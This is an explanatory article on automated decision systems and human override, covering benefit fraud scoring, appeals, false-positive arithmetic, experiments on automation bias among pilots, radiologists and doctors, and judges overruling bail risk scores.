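# Automated decision systems and the limits of human override

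## How automated decisions are made, reviewed and appealed

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about a person or produces a score, flag or recommendation on which someone bases the decision. Governments use such systems to assess benefit claims, screen air travellers and identify suspected fraud. Companies use them to sort job applicants and approve loans. Most of these systems allow some human intervention. An override occurs when an official or professional departs from the software's recommendation, either before the decision takes effect or as it does. An appeal occurs when the person affected later asks someone with the power to change the decision to review it. Many wrong decisions get past both, as much because of staffing, paperwork and habits of trust as because of the software.

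### Rules, models and recommendations

The software need not involve artificial intelligence. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, also includes systems that run on predefined rules. A person writes these rules, such as one that refuses a claim if the household earns more than a set amount. A model trained on past cases contains no such written rule. Its developers give a learning algorithm the records of earlier claims, called training data, with each claim labelled by its outcome. The algorithm then finds the combination of features that best separates the fraudulent claims from the honest ones. If the mix of people or circumstances in the training data differs from the mix among the people the agency later scores, the data are unrepresentative, and the scores may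 be poor for the groups with the fewest examples.

A fixed rule is easier to check because an official can compare it with the law it is meant to apply, but it can still be wrong. Danielle Keats Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008), an early and influential paper on the subject, gives the example of a US federal limit on food stamps. Unemployed adults without children could receive them for three months, with six exceptions that referred to further exceptions, and a programmer might well be tempted to code the three-month limit and leave out the exceptions. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* exempts software that only applies a clear legal criterion, such as a minimum age of 18, because it does not replace anyone's judgement. The exemption is reasonable as long as the code matches the law.

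The Canadian guide also distinguishes full automation, where the system makes the decision alone, from partial automation, where it contributes a score, a summary or an intermediate finding and an officer decides. European data protection law attaches special rights to "solely automated" decisions, those without meaningful human involvement. This distinction is harder to see in practice. A caseworker who accepts a recommendation because the computer produced it contributes little more than a signature, and the EDPS advises organisations whose staff rely heavily on recommendations to treat the process as automated by default.

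### Why institutions automate

The first argument for automation is volume. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) pays pensions and benefits to around 23 million people. In 2025–26 it spent £309.5 billion on these payments and £10.6 billion on running costs, according to the National Audit Office's *DWP's approach to innovation* (2026). The population is ageing, more claimants have complex needs, and the government expects the department to become more productive. The National Audit Office saw signs that the department's experiments, including one that uses AI to keep child maintenance payments going, were helping customers and improving productivity.

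Consistency is another attraction. Software applies a rule the same way every time, and it can handle rules too intricate for most people to remember. Clerks get tired, and some are prejudiced. A clerk who is harder on claimants with foreign names may go undetected for years, because each file looks defensible by itself, whereas an auditor with access to the software can run thousands of cases through it and compare the results. Beyond the Vote (2026), summarising a report by Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, put the cost of mistakes by British officials and agencies in 2024–25 at £1.0 billion in overpaid benefits and £1.2 billion in underpaid ones. Some of those mistakes may lie in the agencies' computers, so the sums don't measure human error alone, but any fair comparison has to weigh the software's errors against errors of this kind.

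Automation also saves on wages. Citron reported that Florida cut the workforce of its benefits department by 43% after automating, and that Texas expected to shed 60% of its eligibility workers within two years. But these savings come partly from losing experienced people who would otherwise check the software's work.

### One claim, from form to appeal

In a hypothetical case, a cleaner with two part-time jobs applies online for help with her rent. She enters her wages, and the agency's software retrieves her earnings from the tax office. One employer paid October's wages late and November's on time, so the tax record shows two months' pay in a single month, far more than she declared. A clerk could resolve the discrepancy at this stage with her payslips, a few minutes to compare the figures and permission to correct the record.

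The software scores the record without a clerk looking at it. TheResult is 74 out of 100, where a higher number means a closer resemblance to past fraud cases. The agency's threshold is 70, and any score above it stops the payment until someone has checked the claim. The human judgement at this stage was made some months earlier, by the managers who chose 70. A threshold of 80 would have let the cleaner's payment through, along with payments to a few more fraudsters. To choose sensibly, managers need test results that show how many honest people each possible threshold would stop. They also need the authority to change the threshold if it performs worse in use than in the tests.

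Her file now goes to a caseworker who can override the flag. Drawing on research by Sterz and colleagues, EDPS says such a reviewer needs a means of intervening, enough information to evaluate the output, real authority to overrule it, and intentions that fit the job. EDPS adds that the reviewer also needs enough time. The cleaner's caseworker would therefore need the reason behind the 74, the payslips, perhaps half an hour to make phone calls, and a manager who will not penalise anyone for an override. Poland's employment offices lacked much of this between 2014 and 2019, when software sorted jobseekers into three categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers could change a category, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do it. Some local managers also discouraged or forbade changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

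If the caseworker confirms the flag, the agency must tell the cleaner. A notice that states only the refusal doesn't give her enough to contest it. She also needs the income figure the agency used, its source, the rule the agency applied and the deadline for an appeal. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* also requires federal departments to give notice before an automated decision, which at least gives people a chance to send in a payslip in time.

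Claimants must find the time and information to appeal, and a website's design can make this harder. Claimants of Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, write to officials through an online journal. *You reap what you code* (2023), a report by the charity Child Poverty Action Group, found that the journal had no specific function for marking a message as a request to revise a decision. If an appeal gets through, the officer who hears it needs the power to replace the decision and an audit trail, meaning a record of the facts and rules that led to it.

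### Counting the flags

The caseworkers' workload depends on how many claims the software flags, including honest ones. Suppose the agency receives 100,000 claims, of which 1% are fraudulent, and the software flags 90% of the fraudulent claims and 5% of the honest ones. The caseworkers would then have 5,850 flagged claims to review, of which 4,950 are honest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
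| Fraudulent | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Honest | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| Total | 5,850 | 94,150 | 100,000 |

Only 900 of the 5,850 flags are right, about 15%. The other 4,950 are false positives: honest people under suspicion. A 5% error rate sounds low, but it applies to 99,000 people, while the 90% success rate applies to 1,000. In general, the share of flags that are right is

(fraud rate × share of frauds caught) ÷ (fraud rate × share of frauds caught + honest rate × share of honest claims flagged),

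which here is 0.009 ÷ (0.009 + 0.0495). If 10% of claims were fraudulent, the same software would be right about two flags in three. A stricter threshold helps too, at a price. If it caught only 70% of the frauds but flagged just 1% of honest claims, 41% of flags would be right, and 300 frauds would slip through instead of 100.

An agency that spends 30 minutes on each file needs 2,925 hours to review 5,850 flags, which is nearly two full-time workers for a year. An agency that spends one minute on each needs under 100 hours, which one person can manage in less than three weeks. Both could truthfully say that a human reviews every flag, but their budgets determine in advance how thorough that review can be. A caseworker with 30 minutes has time to ring the cleaner's employer, while one with a single minute barely has time to read the cleaner's name.

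Appeals are not a reliable measure of the damage. Suppose the one-minute reviewers confirm every flag, 600 people appeal and 540 of them win. The reversal rate, the share of appealed decisions that the appeal body overturns, is 90%, but only about 5% of all the agency's decisions are wrong, including the missed frauds. The high reversal rate also doesn't mean that appeals are working, because 4,410 honest people are still without their money.

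British figures give a sense of the real scale. DWP puts benefit fraud at 2.2% in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), a written answer to an MP. That number cannot simply replace the 1% above because, as DWP's *Background information and methodology note* explains, the fraud estimates use a sample of claims to measure the proportion of spending affected and do not count proven fraud. The department also runs Targeted Case Review, in which staff check Universal Credit claims that may be incorrect. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) reports that in 2024–25 staff found 20% of the claims they reviewed to be incorrect, some of which may have been honest mistakes. The department had expected a higher percentage.

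This kind of checking needs many staff. CPAG's *DWP's targeted case review* recorded that the programme had 840 staff and had completed 25,000 reviews by March 2023, and that it planned to have 5,900 agents two years later. According to Beyond the Vote's summary, 1.15 million reviews have saved £581 million since August 2022, or roughly £500 each. DWP argues that the reviews protect claimants as well as taxpayers, because people who are overpaid can end up in debt when they have to repay the money. Research on how claimants experience the reviews has barely begun. *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration* (Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson, 2026) was the first empirical study and included 22 interviews.

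DWP said in the October 2026 written answer that it used no AI or machine-learning model to refer claims directly for fraud investigation. The following month, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing an AI model to choose which claims to review, with staff making all the decisions. The two statements are compatible because the first rules out only direct referrals, but selecting claims for review still determines who has to produce bank statements.

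### One faulty rule, many wrong decisions

Clerks often make mistakes, but they make different ones. If a hundred clerks split 100,000 claims equally and one of them misunderstands the rule on late wages, the mistake affects at most that clerk's 1,000 claims, and a colleague may notice it. The same mistake in software affects every claimant whose employer paid late.

Between September 2004 and April 2007, Citron reported, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's benefits system, which handled food stamps, welfare payments and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. One rule denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer based on income and asset limits that no law authorised. Another stopped food stamps for people with past drug problems, contrary to state law. Other errors gave food stamps to students who did not work the required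 hours. Although caseworkers reviewed and finalised the computer's decisions throughout, the system produced hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions and calculations. The state's error rate for food stamps rose from about 2.9% before the launch to 7.4% a year later, compared with a national rate of 5.5%.

In principle, a fault in one place is easier to fix than a hundred scattered ones, because a programmer can correct the code and the agency can look up everyone it affected. But Colorado took two years to correct the cancer rule, even though newspapers had written about it. Its system kept no audit trail and could not list the people whose benefits it had ended. One family received 71 conflicting notices about its Medicaid in six months.

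Appeals are badly suited to such faults, because each one normally repairs a single case. Citron saw a deeper difficulty in the test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a Supreme Court case, which American courts use to decide how much of a hearing the government owes someone. Judges weigh what the person stands to lose, and how far an extra safeguard would reduce mistakes, against the safeguard's cost. Suppose an expert would charge $50,000 to work out why a program refuses claims like the cleaner's, and her claim is worth $2,000. The expense is hard to justify for her alone. It would be worthwhile if the same line of code had refused a thousand people, but the others are not part of her case. Citron proposed that agencies make up for some of this with their own quality control, so that finding a bad rule would not depend on one claimant's persistence. In a later essay, excerpted by The Living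 Library, she and the law professor Ryan Calo wrote that the same failures persisted and had in some cases grown worse.

### Trusting the machine too much, or too little

Colorado's caseworkers made the final decisions, but the errors still went through. Citron attributed this to automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or on the absence of a warning, without giving due weight to contrary evidence. TechTarget's *What is automation bias?* divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission and omission. The caseworker who confirms the cleaner's flag despite having her payslips on the desk makes an error of commission, by acting on the machine's wrong advice. A colleague who notices a forged tenancy agreement but pays the claim because the software raised no flag makes an error of omission. Experiments have produced both kinds of error, at rates that depend a good deal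 on the task. Citron thought the bias could affect appeals too, because a hearing officer who is impartial in law, having no connection to either party, may still assume that the computer is right.

The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, the rejection of correct machine advice, which is most likely after people have seen the machine make a mistake. Staff at the cleaner's agency would see many mistakes, because 85% of flags are false. A caseworker who dismissed every flag without reading the file would be right 85% of the time, but would let through all 900 detected frauds.

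## Experiments on following wrong machine advice

The managers of the cleaner's agency can't easily tell whether their caseworkers trust the software too much or too little, because nobody there knows which flags are wrong. Researchers avoid this problem by giving people a task with a known answer, along with advice that appears to come from a machine, and deliberately making some of the advice wrong. They then record what people do.

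### Measuring the bias

The simplest method is to count how often people give the same wrong answer as the machine. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a simulation in which trainee radiologists assessed breast images. It counted trainees as showing automation bias if their rating or treatment plan matched the AI's wrong suggestion. This method can overstate the bias, because some trainees would have made the same mistake without the AI.

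In a stricter test, people answer before they see the advice, and researchers count only the right answers that they then change to wrong ones. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) did this in *Stuck on Suggestions* with 28 pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's estimates beside the images. Wrong advice overturned correct first judgements at a rate of about 7%. Earlier studies in other medical fields found rates between 6% and 11%.

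For estimates on a scale, researchers can also calculate how far the advice moved someone:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

A pathologist who first estimates 40%, sees the AI's estimate of 60% and settles on 50% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. Ignoring the advice would give it a weight of 0, and adopting it outright would give it a weight of 1. According to research that Rosbach and colleagues cite, people typically move about 30% of the way towards someone else's view, while general practitioners who used an AI to assess cancer risk moved 54%. Meeting a well-meaning, independent adviser halfway is usually sensible, but giving advice a high weight does harm when the advice is worse than the person's own judgement.

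Errors of omission need a different design because the machine gives no advice for people to follow. Researchers have to compare people who have the machine with people who don't, on the same events.

### Students and pilots in simulated cockpits

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick made that comparison in a 1999 paper, which Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) described as the first direct test of cockpit tasks with and without a computer's help. Skitka's final report to NASA on this line of research, *Automation*, gives the details. Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights of about eight minutes on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and four gauges, and had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point or a gauge entered its red zone. Half had an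 automated aid that announced these events and told them what to press. The experimenters told these students that the aid could fail but that the map and gauges were always right.

The aid missed six of the 100 events and gave wrong instructions on another six. Students with the aid overlooked an average of 2.44 of the six events it missed, or 41%, while students without it overlooked 0.18, or 3%. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, about 65%, even though the information that would have corrected them was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter of these students followed all six, and only one followed none.

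Yet the students with the aid did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100, compared with 83.68 for those without it. The aid's benefit on the 88 events where it worked outweighed its harm on the 12 where it didn't. But it also changed which events students missed. Those without the aid rarely missed the six events it failed to announce, while those with it missed two in five.

Professional pilots made similar errors. Aviation Today reported a simulation in which pilots, flying with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400, received a false warning of an engine fire. Before the flight, the researchers had reminded them of five other indicators of a fire. Virtually all of them shut the engine down, although they said on a questionnaire afterwards that the warning alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and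 Neerincx, 2026) describes an earlier engine-fire study by Mosier and colleagues, in which an automated checklist advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Of the pilots using it, 75% shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% of those using a traditional checklist.

The pilots' accounts of what they had done were unreliable. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation Bias* that pilots tended to "remember" seeing the cues they would have expected, even though those cues had not been there. A caseworker who says she checked the payslips before confirming a flag could be sincere but mistaken in the same way.

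### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

The best-known medical experiment is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023). Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. They were shown suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI system, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were all right, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

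| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Thomas Dratsch said in *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*, a news item from the radiologists' society RSNA, that his team had expected the AI to sway less experienced readers but was surprised by its effect on the most experienced. The inexperienced readers were also the most likely to follow suggestions that rated an image as more suspicious than it was. In a screening programme, such errors mean further tests for healthy women.

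The gap between the two columns presumably combines the benefit of right suggestions with the harm of wrong ones, and the figures don't include the radiologists' unaided performance, which would help separate the two. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* has an unaided baseline. Nine readers each examined 20 brain scans twice, once with an AI and once without. On scans where the AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers judged 63.3% to be unremarkable when they worked alone and 23.3% when they saw the AI's mark. For moderately experienced readers the share fell from 60.0% to 46.7%, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 63.3%. These percentages are rough because they are based on 30 readings per group.

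Experience therefore protected brain scan readers almost completely but mammogram readers only partly. In aviation, it may even make some errors more likely. Jovchevski and colleagues note that Mosier's team found experienced pilots more prone to errors of omission than inexperienced ones. An agency that assigns senior staff to review flags can't assume that their seniority will prevent errors.

Medical readers make errors of omission too. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, describes an eye-tracking experiment in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the median reader detected 71% alone but 39% with the AI. The group was small and the researchers had deliberately filled the set with AI errors, but the fall resembles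 what happened to Skitka's students when their aid gave no prompt.

### Training, warnings and accuracy cues

If people follow wrong advice because they don't know that machines make mistakes, teaching them should help. In the summer of 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, Ayesha Ali and colleagues ran a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, including how to question a model's output. The trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave each doctor 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. The doctors could consult ChatGPT's recommendations if they wanted to. Half of them, chosen at random, had access to the recommendations as ChatGPT had written them. For the other half, the researchers had planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of the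 six cases.

The doctors with unaltered advice scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with the planted errors. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the doctors in each group chose to consult ChatGPT.

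These averages understate the effect because they include the three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those, the raw gap on the flawed cases was about 23 points. However, the trial does not show that the course was useless. As Sánchez points out, every participant had taken it, so there was no comparison group of untrained doctors, who might have done even worse.

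Skitka had tested training more directly. Her second experiment used the same flight simulation with 144 students, 48 of them working alone and the rest in pairs. Some students learned only that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges, while others learned that they must. A third group also heard about errors of omission and commission and how to avoid them. Half of all the crews saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction.

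Telling students about the errors reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed to 2.59 out of six, compared with 3.84 for those who knew only that they could check. Ordering them to check made no significant difference (3.31), and neither did the "Verify" label or a second crew member. None of these measures reduced errors of omission, which averaged 1.85 out of six. This may be because people have an occasion to check when they receive an instruction, but not when the system gives none. The result is discouraging for a benefits agency, since "staff must verify the output" is probably the easiest safeguard to write into a manual.

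More specific warnings seem to work better than general ones. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial of 72 doctors, again with AI training. Every doctor could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, three of which contained planted errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark test and, for each case, a numerical rating and a traffic light showing how accurate its recommendation was likely to be. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

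The wide interval means the real benefit could be very small. The trial also tested the benchmark score and the traffic light together, so it can't show which helped. Each case rating was the average of scores from three language models from different families. This works when those models detect ChatGPT's error. If all of them shared its mistake, doctors would see a reassuring light beside bad advice and could end up worse off than with no light.

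Soldiers learn to make quick decisions from instruments, which makes them an interesting group to test. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army academy, with 702 members of the public in nine countries who were of similar age and had also attended university. Participants had a few seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then saw a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. In the easier rounds, where the picture contained enough information to check the advice, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. Those percentages seem to include trials with correct advice. When the researchers modelled only the trials with wrong advice, the predicted rates were 8.3% and 18.2%.

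Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when they heard that the adviser had been extensively tested, while the public hardly responded to this. Military training may explain this apparently well-judged trust, but the cadets also knew more about AI to begin with, did better in practice rounds, and took the test in 2025, three years after the public did. The gap remained when the researchers controlled for AI knowledge and practice scores, though other differences between people who get into West Point and people who don't could still explain it.

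### Why people follow wrong advice

Checking a machine's advice takes effort, and Skitka and her colleagues, quoted by Aviation Today, wrote that "most people will take the road of least cognitive effort". Skipping the check is more tempting when the machine is usually right. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) tested what happens when disagreeing with the machine takes more work. The study had 2,784 participants, according to the International AI Safety Report 2026, a review of research on AI risks. They reviewed labels that an AI had put on tables of emissions data. Some only had to mark a label as wrong, while others also had to supply the right one.

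The people who had to supply corrections made fewer of them and let more of the AI's errors stand. They were still slightly more accurate overall, at 68% against 66%, because the extra work also discouraged them from changing labels that were already right. A long override form therefore makes it more likely that an error in someone's record will stay, though a manager who watched only average accuracy might conclude that the form improves decisions.

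Trust built through early success is a second possible cause, but the evidence conflicts. Dratsch's radiologists saw ten right suggestions before the first wrong one. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people make more errors of this kind when automation is always highly accurate than when its accuracy varies. In *Bias in the Loop*, however, the AI's accuracy on the first three tables had no effect on how people handled the next seven. Three tables may be too few to form an impression. It is also unclear how much people's stated trust matters. Skitka's students guessed that their aid was right about 82% of the time, below the true figure of 94%, but still followed most of its wrong instructions.

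Divided attention can't be the whole explanation for the cockpit results, even though the students had to steer continuously while watching the gauges. Dratsch's radiologists showed the same bias with one image in front of them and nothing else to do. Jovchevski and colleagues also cite evidence from Lyell and Coiera that people show the bias when they have a single task, such as reading an electrocardiogram.

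Some researchers have found that people rely more on automation when time is short, and others have found that they rely on it less. Rosbach and colleagues imposed a time limit on half of their images. Under time pressure, the pathologists did not abandon right answers more often, but they relied more on the AI and their errors were larger. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that an error shouldn't count as automation bias if the operator had an unreasonable amount of work. On that view, an agency that allows its reviewers one minute per flag has a staffing problem, which training them about bias would not fix.

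People also put in less effort when they share a task, a tendency psychologists call social loafing, and they may treat a machine as another member of the group. Skitka found that students who felt the aid had relieved them of responsibility made more errors of both kinds. Social loafing would also explain why a second crew member did not help, since each person could rely on the other as well as on the computer. Mosier and colleagues found that imposing accountability on pilots had no significant effect on their performance, though pilots who already felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors. Conscientious people may both feel accountable and check their instruments, in which case imposing accountability would not make others check more.

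Deference to computers in particular may matter less than the name "automation bias" suggests. Sánchez describes an experiment in which doctors received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice harmed their accuracy to a similar extent under both labels. A caseworker might defer to a note from the fraud team as readily as to a computer.

### Not looking, and looking but deferring

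These causes lead to two kinds of failure, which Jovchevski and colleagues call weak and strong automation bias. In the weak form, a person follows the machine without checking easily available evidence that contradicts it. In the strong form, the person has seen the evidence and follows the machine anyway. The cleaner's caseworker shows weak bias if she never opens the payslips. She shows strong bias if she reads them, sees that they add up to far less than the tax record, and still confirms the flag because she assumes the system has information she lacks.

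The distinction matters for blame. Jovchevski and colleagues compare the weak form to negligence and regard the strong form as a surrender of judgement by someone whose job is to exercise it. The distinction also matters for the remedy. Putting the payslips on the same screen as the score might help a caseworker who doesn't look at them, but it wouldn't help one who looks and still defers to the score. For both forms, the philosophers propose tools that add some friction, so that people have to reflect on a recommendation before they accept it.

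Most experiments can't show whether people ignored the contrary evidence or saw it and believed the machine anyway, because they record only the final answer. Skitka's students, for example, may have ignored the gauges or may have seen them and believed the aid. Eye-tracking can show where people looked, but not how they interpreted what they saw. In medicine, the contrary evidence can also be less clear. A faint shadow on a mammogram is weaker evidence than a gauge needle in a red zone, so an unsure radiologist who defers to a system that has been right ten times in a row may be reasoning sensibly.

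### Experts at their own work

Some researchers have looked for automation bias and found little or none. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, tried to explain the disagreement among studies of AI systems that give reasons for their recommendations. Many of the studies that found the bias used crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay and want to finish quickly. These workers made judgements outside their experience, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Three studies that gave experts tasks close to their real work found much weaker evidence of bias, and four others with experts and suitable tasks found none. Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that much of the bias comes from participants who have no reason to review the advice properly.

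This is plausible, but it doesn't explain away Dratsch's results, which came from radiologists reading mammograms. The radiologists may have had less incentive than usual, because no patient's treatment depended on their ratings, but this alone is unlikely to explain a fall to 19.8%.

Experts can also reject most wrong advice and still be less thorough than those working without automated suggestions. In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021), experts labelled passages of clinical text, some with the help of automated suggestions. When a suggested label was wrong, the median user accepted it 17% of the time, with individual rates ranging from 8% to 58%. But the software left some of the harder passages unmarked. In those passages, the median user with suggestions labelled 58% of what needed labelling, compared with 74% for users without suggestions. An auditor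 who checked only how staff handled the software's suggestions would not have seen this difference.

Large trials of medical AI in ordinary use are the strongest reason not to exaggerate the danger. Sánchez reports on a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with AI support or to the standard reading by two radiologists. Screening with AI detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 without it, and cut the reading workload by 44%. If radiologists had been less careful when the AI flagged nothing, more cancers should have been found between screening rounds. There were 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a difference that could be due to chance but shows no sign of harm.

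Ignoring good advice can also do harm. In an American trial that Sánchez also describes, 50 doctors worked through complex written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, those without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors may have dismissed correct suggestions that conflicted with their first impression, but the trial did not test this, and they may instead have asked poor questions. Kahn and colleagues give a deadly example from 1988. The combat system of the American warship USS Vincennes correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the plane down.

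Kahn and colleagues also report that both cadets and members of the public rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, far more often than they followed wrong advice. That comparison probably overstates algorithm aversion. Judging by the number of trials, they seem to have counted every easy round with AI advice, including those where the participant's first answer was already right and didn't need changing.

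### What planted errors can show

Planting errors is a good way to test whether wrong advice changes people's answers. The researcher knows the truth in every case and can randomly choose who sees the error, and neither is possible in a benefits office. The method is much worse at showing how much damage occurs in daily practice, because that depends on how often the machine is wrong, which the researcher sets in an experiment. The suggestions were wrong for 30% of Dratsch's test images and half of Qazi's cases. Sánchez considers 30% far above the error rate of systems in clinical use.

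The very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of images correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. When 30% of suggestions are wrong, their average is 0.7 × 82.3 + 0.3 × 45.5, or about 71%. If only 2% were wrong, the average would be almost 82%, and the bias would barely affect it. The bias would still affect patients, because 100,000 readings would include 2,000 wrong suggestions, and about 740 more wrong ratings than if those suggestions had been right.

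The calculation assumes that people react to rare errors as they do to frequent ones. Lyell and Coiera's finding about highly accurate automation suggests that people may be less alert to rare errors. If so, the experiments understate the harm of each error while overstating the number of errors. Real mistakes may also be harder to catch than planted ones, since a machine is likely to fail on the unclear images and muddled records that people find difficult too. But a doctor with a real patient has more reason to be careful than a volunteer with a written case. Records from courts and child-welfare offices cover decisions with real stakes, but the right answer in those cases is often unknown.

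An experiment that lasts an afternoon also can't show how months of use affect a person's skill. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland whose clinics introduced an AI that points out growths during colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI in the three months before it was introduced, and in 22.4% of those they did without it in the three months after. The study had no control group, so a change in the mix of patients could explain some or all of the fall. If the AI caused the fall, people who review a machine's work could gradually lose the ability to tell when it is wrong.

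## Judges and child-welfare screeners who can overrule a risk score

Judges and child-welfare staff in parts of the United States receive a computed risk score with each case and may overrule it, which they often do. In two studies of bail decisions, judges departed from the software's recommendation in 18% of cases in one and just over 30% in the other. It is harder to establish whether their overrides improved the decisions.

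### The Dane County bail trial

After an arrest in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides at a short hearing whether to set cash bail, which the person must deposit to leave jail, or to grant a "signature bond", which requires no deposit. A scoring tool called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is meant to help the judge decide. It uses nine factors covering the person's age and criminal history, but not race or gender. It produces two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing a court date and one for the risk of a new crime, and a yes-or-no flag for violent crime. A fixed formula combines all three with other information, such as the county's resources, to recommend either cash bail or a signature bond.

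Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed a trial covering 1,891 first arrests, in which the judge saw the PSA in about half of the cases, chosen at random. The researchers counted cash bail as a false positive if the person would have committed no new crime on a signature bond, and a signature bond as a false negative if the person did commit a new crime.

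The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in slightly more than 30% of cases, usually because the recommendation was harsher. Seeing the recommendation raised agreement by about 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0) but did not significantly change the share of wrong decisions. The researchers found a benefit from showing the PSA only where the violence flag was on and the other two scores were fairly high. Showing it in those cases alone would have cut the error rate by about one percentage point. All these figures come from interim data on around 40% of the people in the trial, so the final results may differ.

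### Outcomes that nobody sees

Counting a judge's mistakes is difficult because the judge's decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. If a judge detains 200 people out of 1,000 and releases the rest, court records show how the 800 behaved, but not how many of the 200 would have caused no trouble. Statisticians call this the selective-labels problem. Researchers can't assume that the 200 would have behaved like released people with the same scores, because the judge may have detained them for a reason that the score doesn't include, such as a threat against a witness.

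Randomisation gets round part of the problem. Suppose each half of a trial has 1,000 people, and the same unknown number in each half, say 700, would stay out of trouble if released. Without the PSA the judge releases 500 of these harmless people, and with it 520. The researchers can count the 500 and the 520, because those people went free and committed no crime. They can't count the harmless people who got cash bail, but there must be 20 fewer of them in the second group, whether the unknown total is 700 or 600:

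change in false positives = −(change in harmless people released)

The trial could therefore measure whether the PSA changed the judge's error rate without ever learning what that rate was.

Evaluating the PSA by itself is harder, since no group in the trial had its bail set by software. Where the judge ordered cash bail and the PSA would have released the person, the outcome of release is unknown, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate the best and worst results consistent with the data. The PSA alone would still have produced substantially more false positives than the judge. If a needless cash bail order is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new crime, the judge made better decisions than the PSA would have. Below that ratio, the comparison is inconclusive.

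### Sixty-two judges compared with an algorithm

Judges performed much worse in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), a study of 37,855 cases and 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The city's algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing a court date and of being arrested again, and recommended detention for the 16% of defendants with the highest score for new arrests. Judges overruled 12% of its release recommendations and 54% of its detention recommendations. They generally decided from a written report, before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes.

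The city's court rota worked much like a randomised trial, because the judge a defendant got depended on who was on shift. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score, so their records show how such defendants behave when almost all go free, including those a stricter judge would have detained. The researchers extended the trend across judges to estimate how often defendants below each score would miss court or be arrested again if all were released.

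They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, the benchmark was the estimated misconduct rate among the 80% with the lowest risk scores. Matching the rates keeps a judge's leniency from affecting the comparison, so it depends only on which defendants are released.

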